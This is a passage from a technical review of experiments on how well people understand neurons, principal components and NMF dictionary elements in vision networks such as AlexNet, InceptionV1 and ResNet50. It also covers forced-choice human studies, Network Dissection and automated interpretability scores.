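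Researchers also seldom present neurons this way. They normally show the images that activate a neuron most and let the rest of the layer vary. The experiment presents both components and neurons with a method built to isolate directions, so its results may not apply to neurons shown the usual way.

Two further experiments would help settle the matter. One would compare neurons with components of similar variance. In fc1, the 4,054 components after the first 42 share the remaining 20% of the variance, an average of about 0.005% each, while the average neuron in the layer has 0.024%. Some components in the ranking must therefore have close to the variance of a typical neuron. If people still found those components easier to order, something about PCA's axes would be helping them. If the difference disappeared, variance would be the likelier explanation.

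The other experiment would choose patches by their value on the direction and ignore R, so every row would cover the direction's full range. This would give up the isolation that the researchers wanted, and the images would vary in many irrelevant ways, but both components and neurons would have this problem.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Dey and colleagues consider PCA far from ideal for breaking up a layer's activations, partly because it gives a linear view of activations that may lie along curved surfaces.

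The tilt of an edge is a simple case. An edge looks the same after turning 180 degrees, so its activation vectors should trace a closed loop as it turns. Suppose two neurons have the values r cos 2θ and r sin 2θ, where θ is the tilt and r is the contrast. One axis then runs from vertical edges at one end to horizontal edges at the other. The image patches nearest to points along this axis show strong vertical edges, then fainter ones, then none, then faint horizontal edges that grow stronger. The row never shows an edge turning, because it has no edges at angles in between, such as 30 degrees. People could still easily tell it from a shuffled row, and some might report that the component represents the angle of an edge.

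Dey and colleagues also make a narrower recommendation than their title, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, might suggest. In the abstract, they advise against explaining "networks like AlexNet" in terms of neurons, and they give principal components as one example of a basis that accounts for the distributed code. They propose nonlinear methods such as sparse autoencoders as a next step. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of learned directions, using only a few for each image.

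## Forced-choice experiments on single neurons

In the AlexNet study, participants judged the order of images from the whole range of a neuron's or component's activations. In most experiments on neurons, participants see images from the extremes of that range and predict which new photograph will activate the neuron more. None of these experiments tested principal components, but they measure how well people understand neurons from extreme images, which gives a baseline that another basis would have to beat.

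### The standard task

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task that later studies adopted. Each trial concerns one neuron and has four steps.

1. The screen shows nine reference images that activate the neuron strongly on one side, and nine that activate it weakly on the other.
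2. Two new photographs, the query images, appear between them. One activates the neuron strongly and the other weakly.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they expect to activate the neuron more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The screen reveals the right answer, so participants can learn as they go.

Participants don't need to know what a neuron is. The researchers told those without a technical background that a computer program had favourite images, and asked them to find another favourite.

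To choose the photographs, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over all positions in an image and ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by this average. They took the strongly activating photographs for each neuron from its top 110. This made the task as easy as possible, because the researchers wanted to estimate the most that people could learn from the references.

Like Dey and colleagues, they recorded activations before the ReLU, so the weakly activating images are those with the most negative activations. These images also helped people choose. When one query clearly resembled the weakly activating references, a few participants picked the other. Someone can therefore answer correctly without knowing what excites the neuron.

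### Photographs against synthetic images

In their first experiment, Borowski and colleagues tested ten people who knew convolutional networks on 45 neurons of InceptionV1. They drew 36 of the neurons at random and picked the other nine because they looked interpretable. Participants saw synthetic reference images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, natural exemplars, or no references. The second experiment tested 23 participants on 80 neurons and varied the number of references.

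| Experiment | References | Natural exemplars | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strong, nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second | Nine strong, nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second | One strong | 73% | 64% |

Without reference images, people scored close to chance, so they were learning from the images. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that people did better with them than with synthetic images. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more often confident. Accuracy with photographs barely changed between the two experiments, while accuracy with synthetic images fell by ten percentage points in the second, which used different neurons and participants.

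The ten experts in the second experiment did not differ significantly from the 13 other participants. Hand-picked neurons were slightly easier, but the effect was significant only when the researchers combined the results for both kinds of image. The attractive neurons shown in publications may therefore be fairly typical, at least by this measure.

Photographs have an advantage here because the queries are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how networks respond to natural images. This is reasonable, but people may make the match simply by noticing that two photographs show the same kind of object. Synthetic images also activated the neurons about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimization at the activation level that photographs reach, the synthetic images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

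A neuron's score also depends on how researchers present it. For two neurons in the first experiment, only four of ten people answered correctly with one type of reference, but nine of ten did with the other. One of these neurons was hard with synthetic images and the other with photographs. Ten answers are a small sample, but a gap that large suggests a low score doesn't always mean the neuron itself is hard to understand. The same caution applies to the AlexNet study, because participants saw its neurons only through the nearest-patch search.

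### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

The main argument for synthetic images is that they isolate what causes a neuron to respond, for example by showing whether it responds to a dog's entire face or only to an eye. If that is true, they should help people predict how the neuron's response changes when something covers part of a photograph.

In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this prediction in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly activated an InceptionV1 neuron and covered about 16% of each with a plain square 90 pixels wide. For each photograph, they found the square positions that left the neuron's activation highest and lowest. Participants saw both versions and tried to choose the one that activated the neuron more, using nine strongly activating images as references.

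The researchers recruited 50 crowd workers for each type of reference. The first two authors also did the task to estimate how well engaged experts could do.

| References | Crowd workers | First two authors |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Natural exemplars | 67% | 73% |
| Five natural, four synthetic | 67% | 68% |
| Natural, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
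| None | 60% | 62% |

All four types of reference helped crowd workers, but none helped significantly more than the others. The benefit was small. Without any references, always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible is correct 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the version where the square hides the patch with the least contrast.

The experiment didn't test why natural exemplars did as well as synthetic images. Distracting surroundings probably weren't the main problem with photographs, because blurring them didn't help. Accuracy varied a lot between neurons but usually little between types of reference, so most of the difficulty probably came from the neurons and the query photographs. People also tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effects on the neuron, and even excellent references can't help much when those effects are nearly equal.

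Synthetic images may also be harder to use. The researchers measured how often pairs of participants gave the same answers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs who saw synthetic images scored 0.14, and those who saw photographs scored 0.33. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people use photographs more consistently because photographs are more familiar. If so, synthetic images might isolate causes better but lose that advantage because people struggle to interpret them.

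In the earlier experiment, people were right 92% of the time about which of two very different photographs activated a neuron more strongly. The occlusion results show that they are much worse at telling which part of a photograph the neuron's activation depends on.

### Larger networks and differences between neurons

Neurons in larger networks could be easier to understand because a network with more neurons might need less superposition, and because networks trained on more data make decisions that agree more closely with people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) by giving the standard task to crowd workers.

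They compared nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about a million photographs to 400 million. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 neurons and kept the 76,000 responses, from over 1,900 participants, that passed their quality checks. For example, the checks removed people who missed more than one of five obvious trials or who finished implausibly fast.

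With natural exemplars, people scored about 80% on every network. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs in all seven networks where the researchers tested them. (They left out the two transformers because the field has no accepted way to make such images for them.)

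This result shows that researchers can't count on scale to make neurons readable. It doesn't show that larger networks have as much superposition as smaller ones, since the task can't reliably detect superposition. A larger network may also learn more features, which would use up the extra neurons.

Scores varied much more between neurons in the same network than between networks. In a pilot comparison of two networks, neurons' scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so the researchers calculated that they would need at least 86 neurons per network to reliably detect a ten-point difference between averages. A comparison between neurons and components has the same problem, because a few unusually clear neurons or components could decide the result.

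Zimmermann and colleagues also looked for properties that would predict which neurons people understand. One was selectivity, meaning how many photographs don't activate a neuron at all. They found no strong relationship between selectivity and accuracy, with correlations ranging from −0.10 to 0.40 across the nine networks. The AlexNet study ranked neurons by variance, so it may have passed over neurons that respond strongly but rarely. If selectivity is only weakly related to interpretability in AlexNet too, that ranking probably didn't lower the neurons' scores much.

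The researchers estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost about $25,000, which is one reason to look for automated versions of the task.

### Whether people can name what they see

Participants can pick the right photograph without being able to say what a neuron responds to. In *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) asked people to put it into words. They generated 100 synthetic images for each of 3,299 AlexNet neurons, using a separate network to make them look realistic. Participants said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it.

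An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), reports 333 participants. About five people judged each neuron.

| AlexNet layer | Neurons tested | Neurons where at least 80% of people saw a common object | How often the name matched the neuron's most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
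| conv5 | 256 | 4.3% | 34% |
| fc1 | 2,048 | 3.1% | 23% |
| fc3 (output) | 995 | 59.3% | 95% |

The last column covers only the neurons that passed the 80% threshold. The paper refers to the fully connected layers fc1 and fc3 as "fc6" and "fc8".

People may have found more of the conv5 and fc1 neurons meaningful than the low figures suggest, because Gale and colleagues told participants to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. A neuron that responds to fur would therefore count as a failure. Results from the output layer also suggest that the images don't show everything that neurons represent. Each output neuron is trained to detect one named category, but about 41% of them fell short of the threshold.

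Components had one of their largest advantages over neurons in fc1, which fits the idea that single neurons in that layer rarely correspond to objects. But nobody has asked people to name AlexNet's components, which might be no easier to name than its neurons.

### Newer synthetic images

Most of these experiments used synthetic images that maximize a neuron's response, and such images are often filled with repeated patterns. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, instead collect real image patches that strongly activate the neuron, then adjust a synthetic image until its activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of the patches.

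For each channel, the method sorts the synthetic image's activations by size, does the same for the real patches, and compares the two lists:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ (z₍ᵢ₎ − r₍ᵢ₎)²

Here n is the number of positions, z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th largest activation in the synthetic image, and r₍ᵢ₎ is the average of the i-th largest activations in the real patches. If a channel responds to eyes and is strongly active at 5% of positions in the real patches, a synthetic image with eyes over half its area would have far too many high activations, and the optimization would remove most of them.

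This alone could reproduce irrelevant things that often appear in the patches, such as the grass around an animal. So for neurons inside the network, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by its estimated contribution to the target neuron's response.

*VITAL* reports a test with 42 people, based on the 2021 protocol, that covered nine neurons inside ResNet50. People answered correctly 95% of the time with the paper's new images, 89% with images from MACO, an earlier method that gives each image the frequency content of a typical photograph, and 87% with a standard version of activation maximization. If each person saw each neuron once and the three methods were used equally often, that is 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126. The new images are probably easier to read, but nine neurons are too few to show how large the improvement is in general.

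In another study, 58 volunteers rated the images and described what they saw. The new method did better than competing methods on almost every question, but the volunteers still had low confidence in the images for some neurons inside the network.

Neither study lists natural exemplars among the methods it compared, so the results don't show whether synthetic images now help people as much as photographs do. The new images also depend on strongly activating photographs, which researchers could show to people instead. To be worth using, the new images would have to help people more than those photographs do, perhaps by leaving out irrelevant background.

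### What another basis would have to beat

With natural exemplars, participants chose correctly a little over 90% of the time for InceptionV1 in the laboratory, and crowd workers did so about 80% of the time across nine networks. Components or any other directions have to beat this accuracy, but the figures can't be compared directly with those for AlexNet's components, because the network, the participants and the task were all different. A proper comparison would test neurons and components from the same layer in the same experiment.

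The standard task would suit components well because it shows both extremes, and both ends of a component have a meaning. It also selects images only by their response along the direction, so low-variance neurons avoid the disadvantage they may have in the nearest-patch search. But if people already score over 90% on neurons, they have little room to do better on components. Harder queries would leave more room and also test whether people understand more than the extremes.

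### The problem with showing only the strongest responses

In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues normally took the queries and strongly activating references from the 200 or so photographs, out of more than a million, that activated a neuron most. They repeated the experiment with less extreme queries on ResNet50 and on a version of it trained with 400 million captioned images. The references stayed the same, but the queries came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the neuron's activations. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the neuron strongly, though more than 10,000 others activate it more.

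Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and further at lower percentiles. With synthetic images, which the researchers tested only on the ordinary ResNet50, people scored close to chance on the harder queries. Neurons that were easy to understand in the original task weren't reliably easy in the harder versions.

Part of the drop is unsurprising, because the two queries are closer together in activation. The researchers considered whether weaker activations might come from a separate kind of behaviour that the references couldn't reveal. They found that activations form one smooth peak rather than separate clusters, and concluded that the harder task was fair. But a smooth peak doesn't rule out a separate kind of behaviour. In the earlier example of fur and wheels on overlapping directions, the first neuron's strongest images all showed fur, although wheels activated it too. If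 both features varied in strength, its activations could still form one smooth peak.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that images that activate a neuron less strongly are often very different from those that activate it most, and can't be reliably predicted from them. They also found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect.

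For example, suppose that out of 1,000 photographs, a neuron has an activation of 10 for one photograph, an activation of 1 for 300 others, and 0 for the rest. If its effect on the next layer is proportional to its activation, the strong response contributes 10 units in total and the weak ones contribute 300. Someone who perfectly understood only the strong response would understand about 3% of what the neuron does.

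The photographs that activate a neuron most can be misleading about what it responds to, as an fc1 neuron from the study by Gale and colleagues shows. Of its top 60 photographs, 59 show monarch butterflies, so people would probably find the neuron very easy in the standard task. But 72 of the 1,241 monarch photographs don't activate it at all. Even with the threshold that best separates monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the photographs above the threshold don't show monarchs.

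That last figure is less bad than it sounds, because monarchs make up fewer than one in 500 of the photographs. Even a threshold that let through 90% of monarchs and only 10% of other photographs would let through mostly photographs without monarchs. The neuron carries information about monarchs, but "monarch detector" is a poor description of its activity as a whole.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts instead of by its strongest response alone. Human experiments could also cover weaker responses by keeping the standard task but drawing the query images from the whole range of activations, for both neurons and components.

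## Experiments on other learned directions

With natural exemplars, people choose the right photograph for a neuron about 80% of the time. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin and colleagues, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) tested whether people do better with directions found by non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). It is the largest human comparison of neurons with other directions. Colin and colleagues posted an earlier version in 2024 as *Local vs distributed representations*. NMF can give very different results from PCA on the same activations.

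### How NMF differs from PCA

NMF starts with a table A of activations, with one row per image and one column per neuron. No entry can be negative, so researchers use activations recorded after the ReLU. The method approximates A as the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZDᵀ, with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

Each column of D is a dictionary element, which is a direction in activation space. Each row of Z gives the amount of each element in one image. The image's activation vector is roughly z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, a sum in which elements can be added but never subtracted. The algorithm finds the tables by improving Z with D fixed, then improving D with Z fixed, and repeating until the error stops falling. Different starting points can lead to different answers.

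Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that PCA solves the same approximation problem under a different constraint. Its directions must be perpendicular, but both tables can contain negative numbers. PCA can therefore add something and then subtract part of it, which Lee and Seung (2001) call cancellation.

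For example, suppose fur gives three neurons the activations (2, 1, 0), wheels give them (0, 1, 2), and each appears in a separate half of the photographs. NMF with two elements recovers exactly these two directions, although they are 78 degrees apart. PCA first subtracts the mean, (1, 1, 1), and then finds a single component proportional to (1, 0, −1), with fur at one end and wheels at the other. To rebuild the activations for a fur photograph, PCA starts from the average of fur and wheels, then adds fur and subtracts wheels.

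NMF's extra constraint makes its reconstructions slightly less accurate than PCA's. When Fel and colleagues applied both methods to the last layer of ResNet50, one ImageNet class at a time, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA and 0.57 for NMF. But PCA used every component for every image, while NMF set 44% of the amounts to zero. PCA's directions also changed more than NMF's when the researchers refitted both methods on different subsets of the images.

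### How each neuron got its partner

Colin and colleagues used a version of NMF from *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), which averages the activations of image crops over positions and then factorizes them. In *CRAFT*'s human test, people saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different dictionary element. Non-experts were right 61% of the time and machine-learning experts 70%, compared with 20% for guessing. The test did not compare dictionary elements with neurons.

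To make the comparison, Colin and colleagues paired each neuron with one dictionary element.

1. They took 80 ResNet50 neurons, based on the ones that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested in 2023. The neurons came from 43 layers.
2. For each neuron, they found the 300 photographs that activated it most.
3. They factorized the whole layer's activations for those photographs into ten dictionary elements.
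4. They noted which element was strongest in each photograph, and kept the one that was strongest most often.
5. They ranked photographs by their response to that element and used the ranking to choose images for the trials.

If a neuron responds to several patterns, the factorization is meant to separate them. The researchers wanted more elements than the neuron had patterns, and expected the extra elements to capture noise.

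Participants then did the standard task. One group saw only neurons and another only dictionary elements. Each person did 40 trials, each on a different neuron or element. The researchers made ten versions of every trial with different photographs, so that no score would depend on a single set of images. They repeated the comparison on VGG16, again with 80 neurons.

| Experiment | Dictionary elements | Neurons | Difference |
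|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50, with matched image categories | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 points |

People did better with dictionary elements each time, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. The earlier version of the paper also describes a ResNet50 experiment in which synthetic images replaced four of the nine photographs in each set of references. Accuracy fell but was still higher for dictionary elements (80.0%) than for neurons (74.1%).

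### Answering by elimination

The second experiment matched image categories to stop people from answering by elimination, as a few participants had done in the study by Borowski and colleagues. In one trial, the weakly activating references showed monkeys, and so did one of the two query images. Participants could tell that the neuron didn't respond to monkeys and pick the other query, even though it was hard to say what the strongly activating images had in common.

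To block this shortcut, Colin and colleagues looked up the ImageNet categories of the strongly activating images. They then looked for ten photographs with the same mix of categories among the 400 that activated the neuron or element least. If they couldn't find ten, they tried broader categories, such as "retriever" instead of "golden retriever", and moved up as many as three levels.

With this control, the neurons' score fell by 2.6 points and the dictionary elements' score rose by 1.6. We would expect this if elimination had been helping people more with neurons, but the change in the gap was not statistically significant. Colin and colleagues also acknowledge that the control only partly worked. Many trials had to use the broader categories, and two images can share a broad category and still look very different.

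*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, measured how much elimination can contribute. In trials on single neurons, it replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each neuron's ranking. These photographs reveal almost nothing about what excites the neuron, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

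The baseline for ResNet50's neurons may therefore be nearer 60% than 50%. Nobody has measured it for dictionary elements. If elimination is easier for these elements, some of their advantage in the first experiment could come from the weakly activating images. The larger gap in the second experiment makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the control is imperfect.

The follow-up dropped the forced choice, so participants had no second photograph to eliminate. They studied directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from six vision transformers. Some clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the direction to be active, and others described the direction in words. Median click scores ranged from 71 to 86 across the six networks, on a scale where 50 means a spot with average activation. People were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, the network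 with the lowest click score, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a direction. This part of the study didn't test neurons or principal components.

### Whether the network uses the directions

Colin and colleagues used ablation to check that the network relies on the directions that participants saw. They set the neuron or dictionary element to zero and measured how far the network's score for the image's category fell:

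Δy = y − y′

Here y is the score before the ablation and y′ the score after it. They averaged the drop over the 300 photographs that most activated each neuron or element. In the earlier version of the paper, dictionary elements mattered more than neurons everywhere except in the first of ResNet50's four blocks. The published version concludes more cautiously that the elements matter at least as much as neurons.

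The cautious wording seems right, because the two ablations differ in size. Ten dictionary elements approximate the layer's whole activation vector, so deleting the most common one can remove a large part of it. Deleting a neuron changes one number out of as many as 2,048. A bigger drop for the dictionary element therefore doesn't show that it functions as a unit in the network, although the check does show that participants were looking at patterns the network uses.

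### Whether the choice of partner favours the dictionary

The experiment compared each neuron with the most common of ten patterns found in that neuron's top images, which could unfairly favor the dictionary.

Suppose 200 of a neuron's top 300 photographs show cat faces and 100 show car fronts. Its partner would probably be a cat-face element whose references all show cats. If people notice only the majority pattern, they will always be right about the partner. For the neuron, they will be right whenever the query shows a cat and half the time when it shows a car, or 83% of the time overall. The partner scores higher because it leaves out the cars, but someone who wants to know what the neuron responds to still needs an explanation for the cars.

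Colin and colleagues defend their rule for choosing among the ten elements against two alternatives. They argue that a random choice would often pick an element that had captured only noise, and that choosing the element that mattered most to the network's output would be unfair to the neurons, which nobody had selected for importance. Their rule does not depend on how an element looks to people.

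These are good reasons not to choose at random, but the researchers could have sampled elements in proportion to how often each was strongest. In the example, a third of the trials would then test the car element, and noise would rarely appear. If people recognized cars as easily as cats, the dictionary would keep its full advantage. The study didn't test the less common elements, but the rule is a problem only if they are harder to understand than the dominant one.

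In the earlier version of the paper, Colin and colleagues also tried choosing the element that was strongest most often across 2,900 photographs instead of the neuron's top 300. People scored 81% with these elements, about two points above the neurons, which was not a significant difference. The researchers compared the two rules further and kept the original for the other experiments. The later results make it unlikely that the advantage was a fluke, but its size probably depends on how researchers choose the elements.

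The study also fitted a separate dictionary for each neuron, using the photographs that activate it most. Doing this for every neuron in a layer of 2,048 would produce 20,480 elements, many of them near-duplicates. The result shows that people can understand a neuron's main pattern better than the neuron itself, but not whether they could understand a single dictionary for the whole layer.

### Comparing two networks

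The choice of directions can also change which network looks easier to understand. With neurons, VGG16 scored 0.9 points higher than ResNet50 in the experiment with matched categories. With dictionary elements, ResNet50 scored 3.6 points higher than VGG16.

To explain the reversal, Colin and colleagues measured axis alignment, which is high when single neurons each carry most of a pattern and low when patterns are spread over many neurons. ResNet50 scored 0.40 and VGG16 0.45. By this explanation, ResNet50 has clear patterns that its neurons mix together, so a test on neurons underrates it.

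The explanation is plausible, but a difference of 0.05 between two networks is weak evidence for it. If it is correct, the benefit of using directions other than single neurons will vary between networks. The advantage that Dey and colleagues found for principal components in AlexNet could then be larger or smaller in other networks, even with the same method.

### What carries over to principal components

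These results show that people can understand some directions better than neurons. They don't show that this is true of principal components, because components lack the properties that probably make dictionary elements easy to understand. A dictionary element can only add to an image's representation, so the images that activate it most strongly show everything it represents. A component has both a positive and a negative end, and it can mix unrelated features because it must be perpendicular to the other components.

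The only study that tested both NMF and PCA with people found a large difference between them. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) tested 157 participants on directions from late layers. It also included a third method, clustering, which grouped similar activation vectors and used the centre of each group as a direction. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and five rows of example images, each row illustrating a different direction. They had to pick the row that matched the region, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

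| Network and photographs | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

On the two ImageNet networks, people who saw principal components were about as confident as those who saw NMF directions, but they were wrong much more often.

Two features of the design probably made PCA do worse than it could have. The example images came only from the high end of each component, so participants saw half of what it represented. Zhang and colleagues also fitted each set of directions to photographs of a single class. PCA describes how images differ from their mean, so it leaves out anything they all share. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which PCA may treat as unimportant if every photograph in the class contains one. Components fitted to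 all of ImageNet wouldn't have this problem, because most of its photographs don't show dogs.

These results and the finding of Dey and colleagues do not establish a ranking of NMF first, components second and neurons last, because each comparison used a different task, and the components came from different networks and different sets of photographs. The two NMF studies alone would fit either order for components and neurons. If people score 85% on dictionary elements and 76% on neurons, a component that does worse than the dictionary elements could score 80%, above the neurons, or 60%, below them.

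A version of Colin and colleagues' experiment with a third group of participants, who would see principal components, would answer the question directly. The researchers would have to fit PCA to the whole layer rather than to each neuron's top 300 photographs. If all 300 showed dog faces, PCA would discard the face, because the photographs all share it, and might return a component that runs from dogs facing left to dogs facing right. The researchers could instead pair each neuron with the whole-layer component that gives it the most weight, and the references could show both ends of that component.

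## Measurements made without human judges

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers have also compared directions by calculation. Some calculations are meant to predict how well people would understand a direction. Others measure how much of a layer's activity, or of the network's accuracy, depends on it. Principal components do very well on activity and fairly well on accuracy. We learn much less about them from the first kind of calculation, because researchers have mostly applied it to neurons and other learned directions.

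### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

*Network Dissection*, the source of the rotation test mentioned earlier, compares the places where a neuron is active with things that people have labelled in photographs. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe the procedure in detail in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. The procedure uses Broden, a set of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so they show which part of a picture is a cat and which part is the cat's leg.

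1. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the labelled image, and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels M with the labelled pixels L.
5. Give the neuron the label of the best-matching concept, provided that the match exceeds 0.04.

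The measure of a match is the intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its neurons match.

A threshold of 0.04 is low. If a concept covers as many pixels as the neuron marks, the neuron passes when about 8% of its marked pixels fall on the concept, which is still about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

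To check the labels, the researchers showed crowd workers the patches that most activated AlexNet neurons and asked whether a label described most of them. In conv5, 71% of the votes on automatic labels were positive, compared with 91% for labels written by people. In conv1, the figures were 37% and 82%. The procedure can find only the concepts labeled in Broden, so a neuron that responds to a recognizable pattern Broden doesn't label will score badly.

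In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) tested measures that match neurons to concepts. They altered the concept labels massively, and the scores from many common measures stayed the same. IoU does change in at least one such case. If a neuron marks exactly the labelled pixels and someone deletes half of the labels at random, its IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, while the share of the remaining labelled pixels that it marks stays at 100%.

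### What the rotation test leaves open

When Zhou and colleagues replaced conv5's 256 neurons with a completely random rotation of them, the number of matched concepts fell by 80%. The layer remained about as useful. When they retrained AlexNet's last three layers, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with rotated activations and 51.9% with unrotated ones. For a few concepts, such as heads, the patches that most activated a rotated direction still looked highly consistent, and the worse match was visible only in the IoU over the whole collection. People who saw only those patches might have rated the direction as highly as a neuron.

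The result is strong evidence against random directions, but principal components aren't random directions. Suppose the 256 neurons are independent, each with a variance of 1. A random direction typically gives each neuron a weight of about 1/16. If one neuron is five standard deviations above its mean, the direction's response rises by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so its top images depend on chance combinations of many neurons.

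Suppose instead that 16 of the neurons always rise and fall together because they respond to the same pattern. A component that weights each of them by 1/4 has a standard deviation of 4. When all 16 are five standard deviations above their means, the component's response rises by 20, which is also five of its own standard deviations. The pattern stands out as clearly on the component as on any of the neurons. In other layers, a component may combine unrelated features, as it did with fur and wheels, and match no single pattern. We can't determine from the rotation test which case is more common.

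Applying *Network Dissection* to components wouldn't fully settle the matter either, because the procedure suits properties that cover a small part of the picture. It marks only the 0.5% of pixels where a direction's activation is highest. If a colour covers 12.5% of all pixels, even a direction that marks only that colour has an IoU of 0.5/12.5, or 0.04, and doesn't pass. A component that ordered patches perfectly from dark to bright would probably fail for this reason. The procedure also wouldn't measure the component's low end.

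### Measuring how similar the top images are

Klindt and colleagues use no concept labels in their main score, the interpretability index. It measures how much the images that most activate a direction u resemble each other:

II(u) = (1/M) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here x₁ to x_M are the top images, M is 5, and sim measures how similar two images are. The researchers mainly used LPIPS, which runs both images through a trained network such as AlexNet and compares the activations in several layers. A direction scores much higher if its top five images all show keyboards than if they show a keyboard, a dog and three landscapes.

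LPIPS was tested against people on the standard forced-choice task. It picked whichever query image was closest to one of the strongly activating references, and its choices were compared with human answers from the 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. Agreement was best in the early layers of ResNet50, where the AUC reached 0.71, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even there, LPIPS often disagreed with people.

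The researchers therefore compared the 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet50, layer 1, with directions from PCA, ICA, NMF and K-means, a clustering method like the one Zhang and colleagues tested. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The human data came from networks trained on ImageNet, so we don't know how well the index agrees with people on this network. K-means scored highest, and directions from a sparse autoencoder scored lower than K-means but higher than the neurons.

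Klindt and colleagues plot the scores for PCA next to those for neurons, but they don't say which were higher. Their text supports ranking principal components below K-means, but not above or below neurons.

The index probably favours K-means. Images near the centre of a group have similar activation vectors, so they are likely to be similar in another network too. The top images for a component share only a high value along one direction and can otherwise differ. The index also doesn't measure gradual change from one end of a component to the other, which participants looked for in the AlexNet study.

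K-means directions also beat neurons in an untrained version of the network with random weights, so part of their advantage must come from the photographs and the network's architecture rather than from training. Training made the directions' predictability depend less on simple properties such as colour and more on the category of the image.

### Automating the forced-choice task

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed a more accurate substitute for people. Their machine interpretability score does the same task as the participants, with strongly activating references E⁺, weakly activating references E⁻, and one query image of each kind, q⁺ and q⁻. It estimates the probability of a correct answer as

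p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

with Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) and Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻).

The function s gives the average similarity between a query and a set of references. It uses DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned to match people's judgments of which images look alike. The function σ converts the result into a probability, and α sets how quickly that probability approaches 0 or 1. A neuron's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

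The researchers tuned α on 5% of the 767 neurons with human data. Across all 767, the correlation between the score and people's accuracy was 0.80. Each neuron's human accuracy came from only about 30 answers, so even a perfect score would have reached a correlation of about 0.82. For the average accuracy of whole networks, the correlation was 0.98.

They also used the score to predict how well people would do on neurons nobody had tested. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and the 42 lowest-scoring of these neurons in each of two networks, InceptionV1 and ResNet50, and gave the task to 236 crowd workers. People did best on the high-scoring neurons, worse on randomly chosen ones, and worst on the low-scoring ones.

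The score is thus an excellent substitute for the standard task, but it shares the task's weaknesses. We can rearrange the formula to show one of them:

Δ₊ − Δ₋ = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

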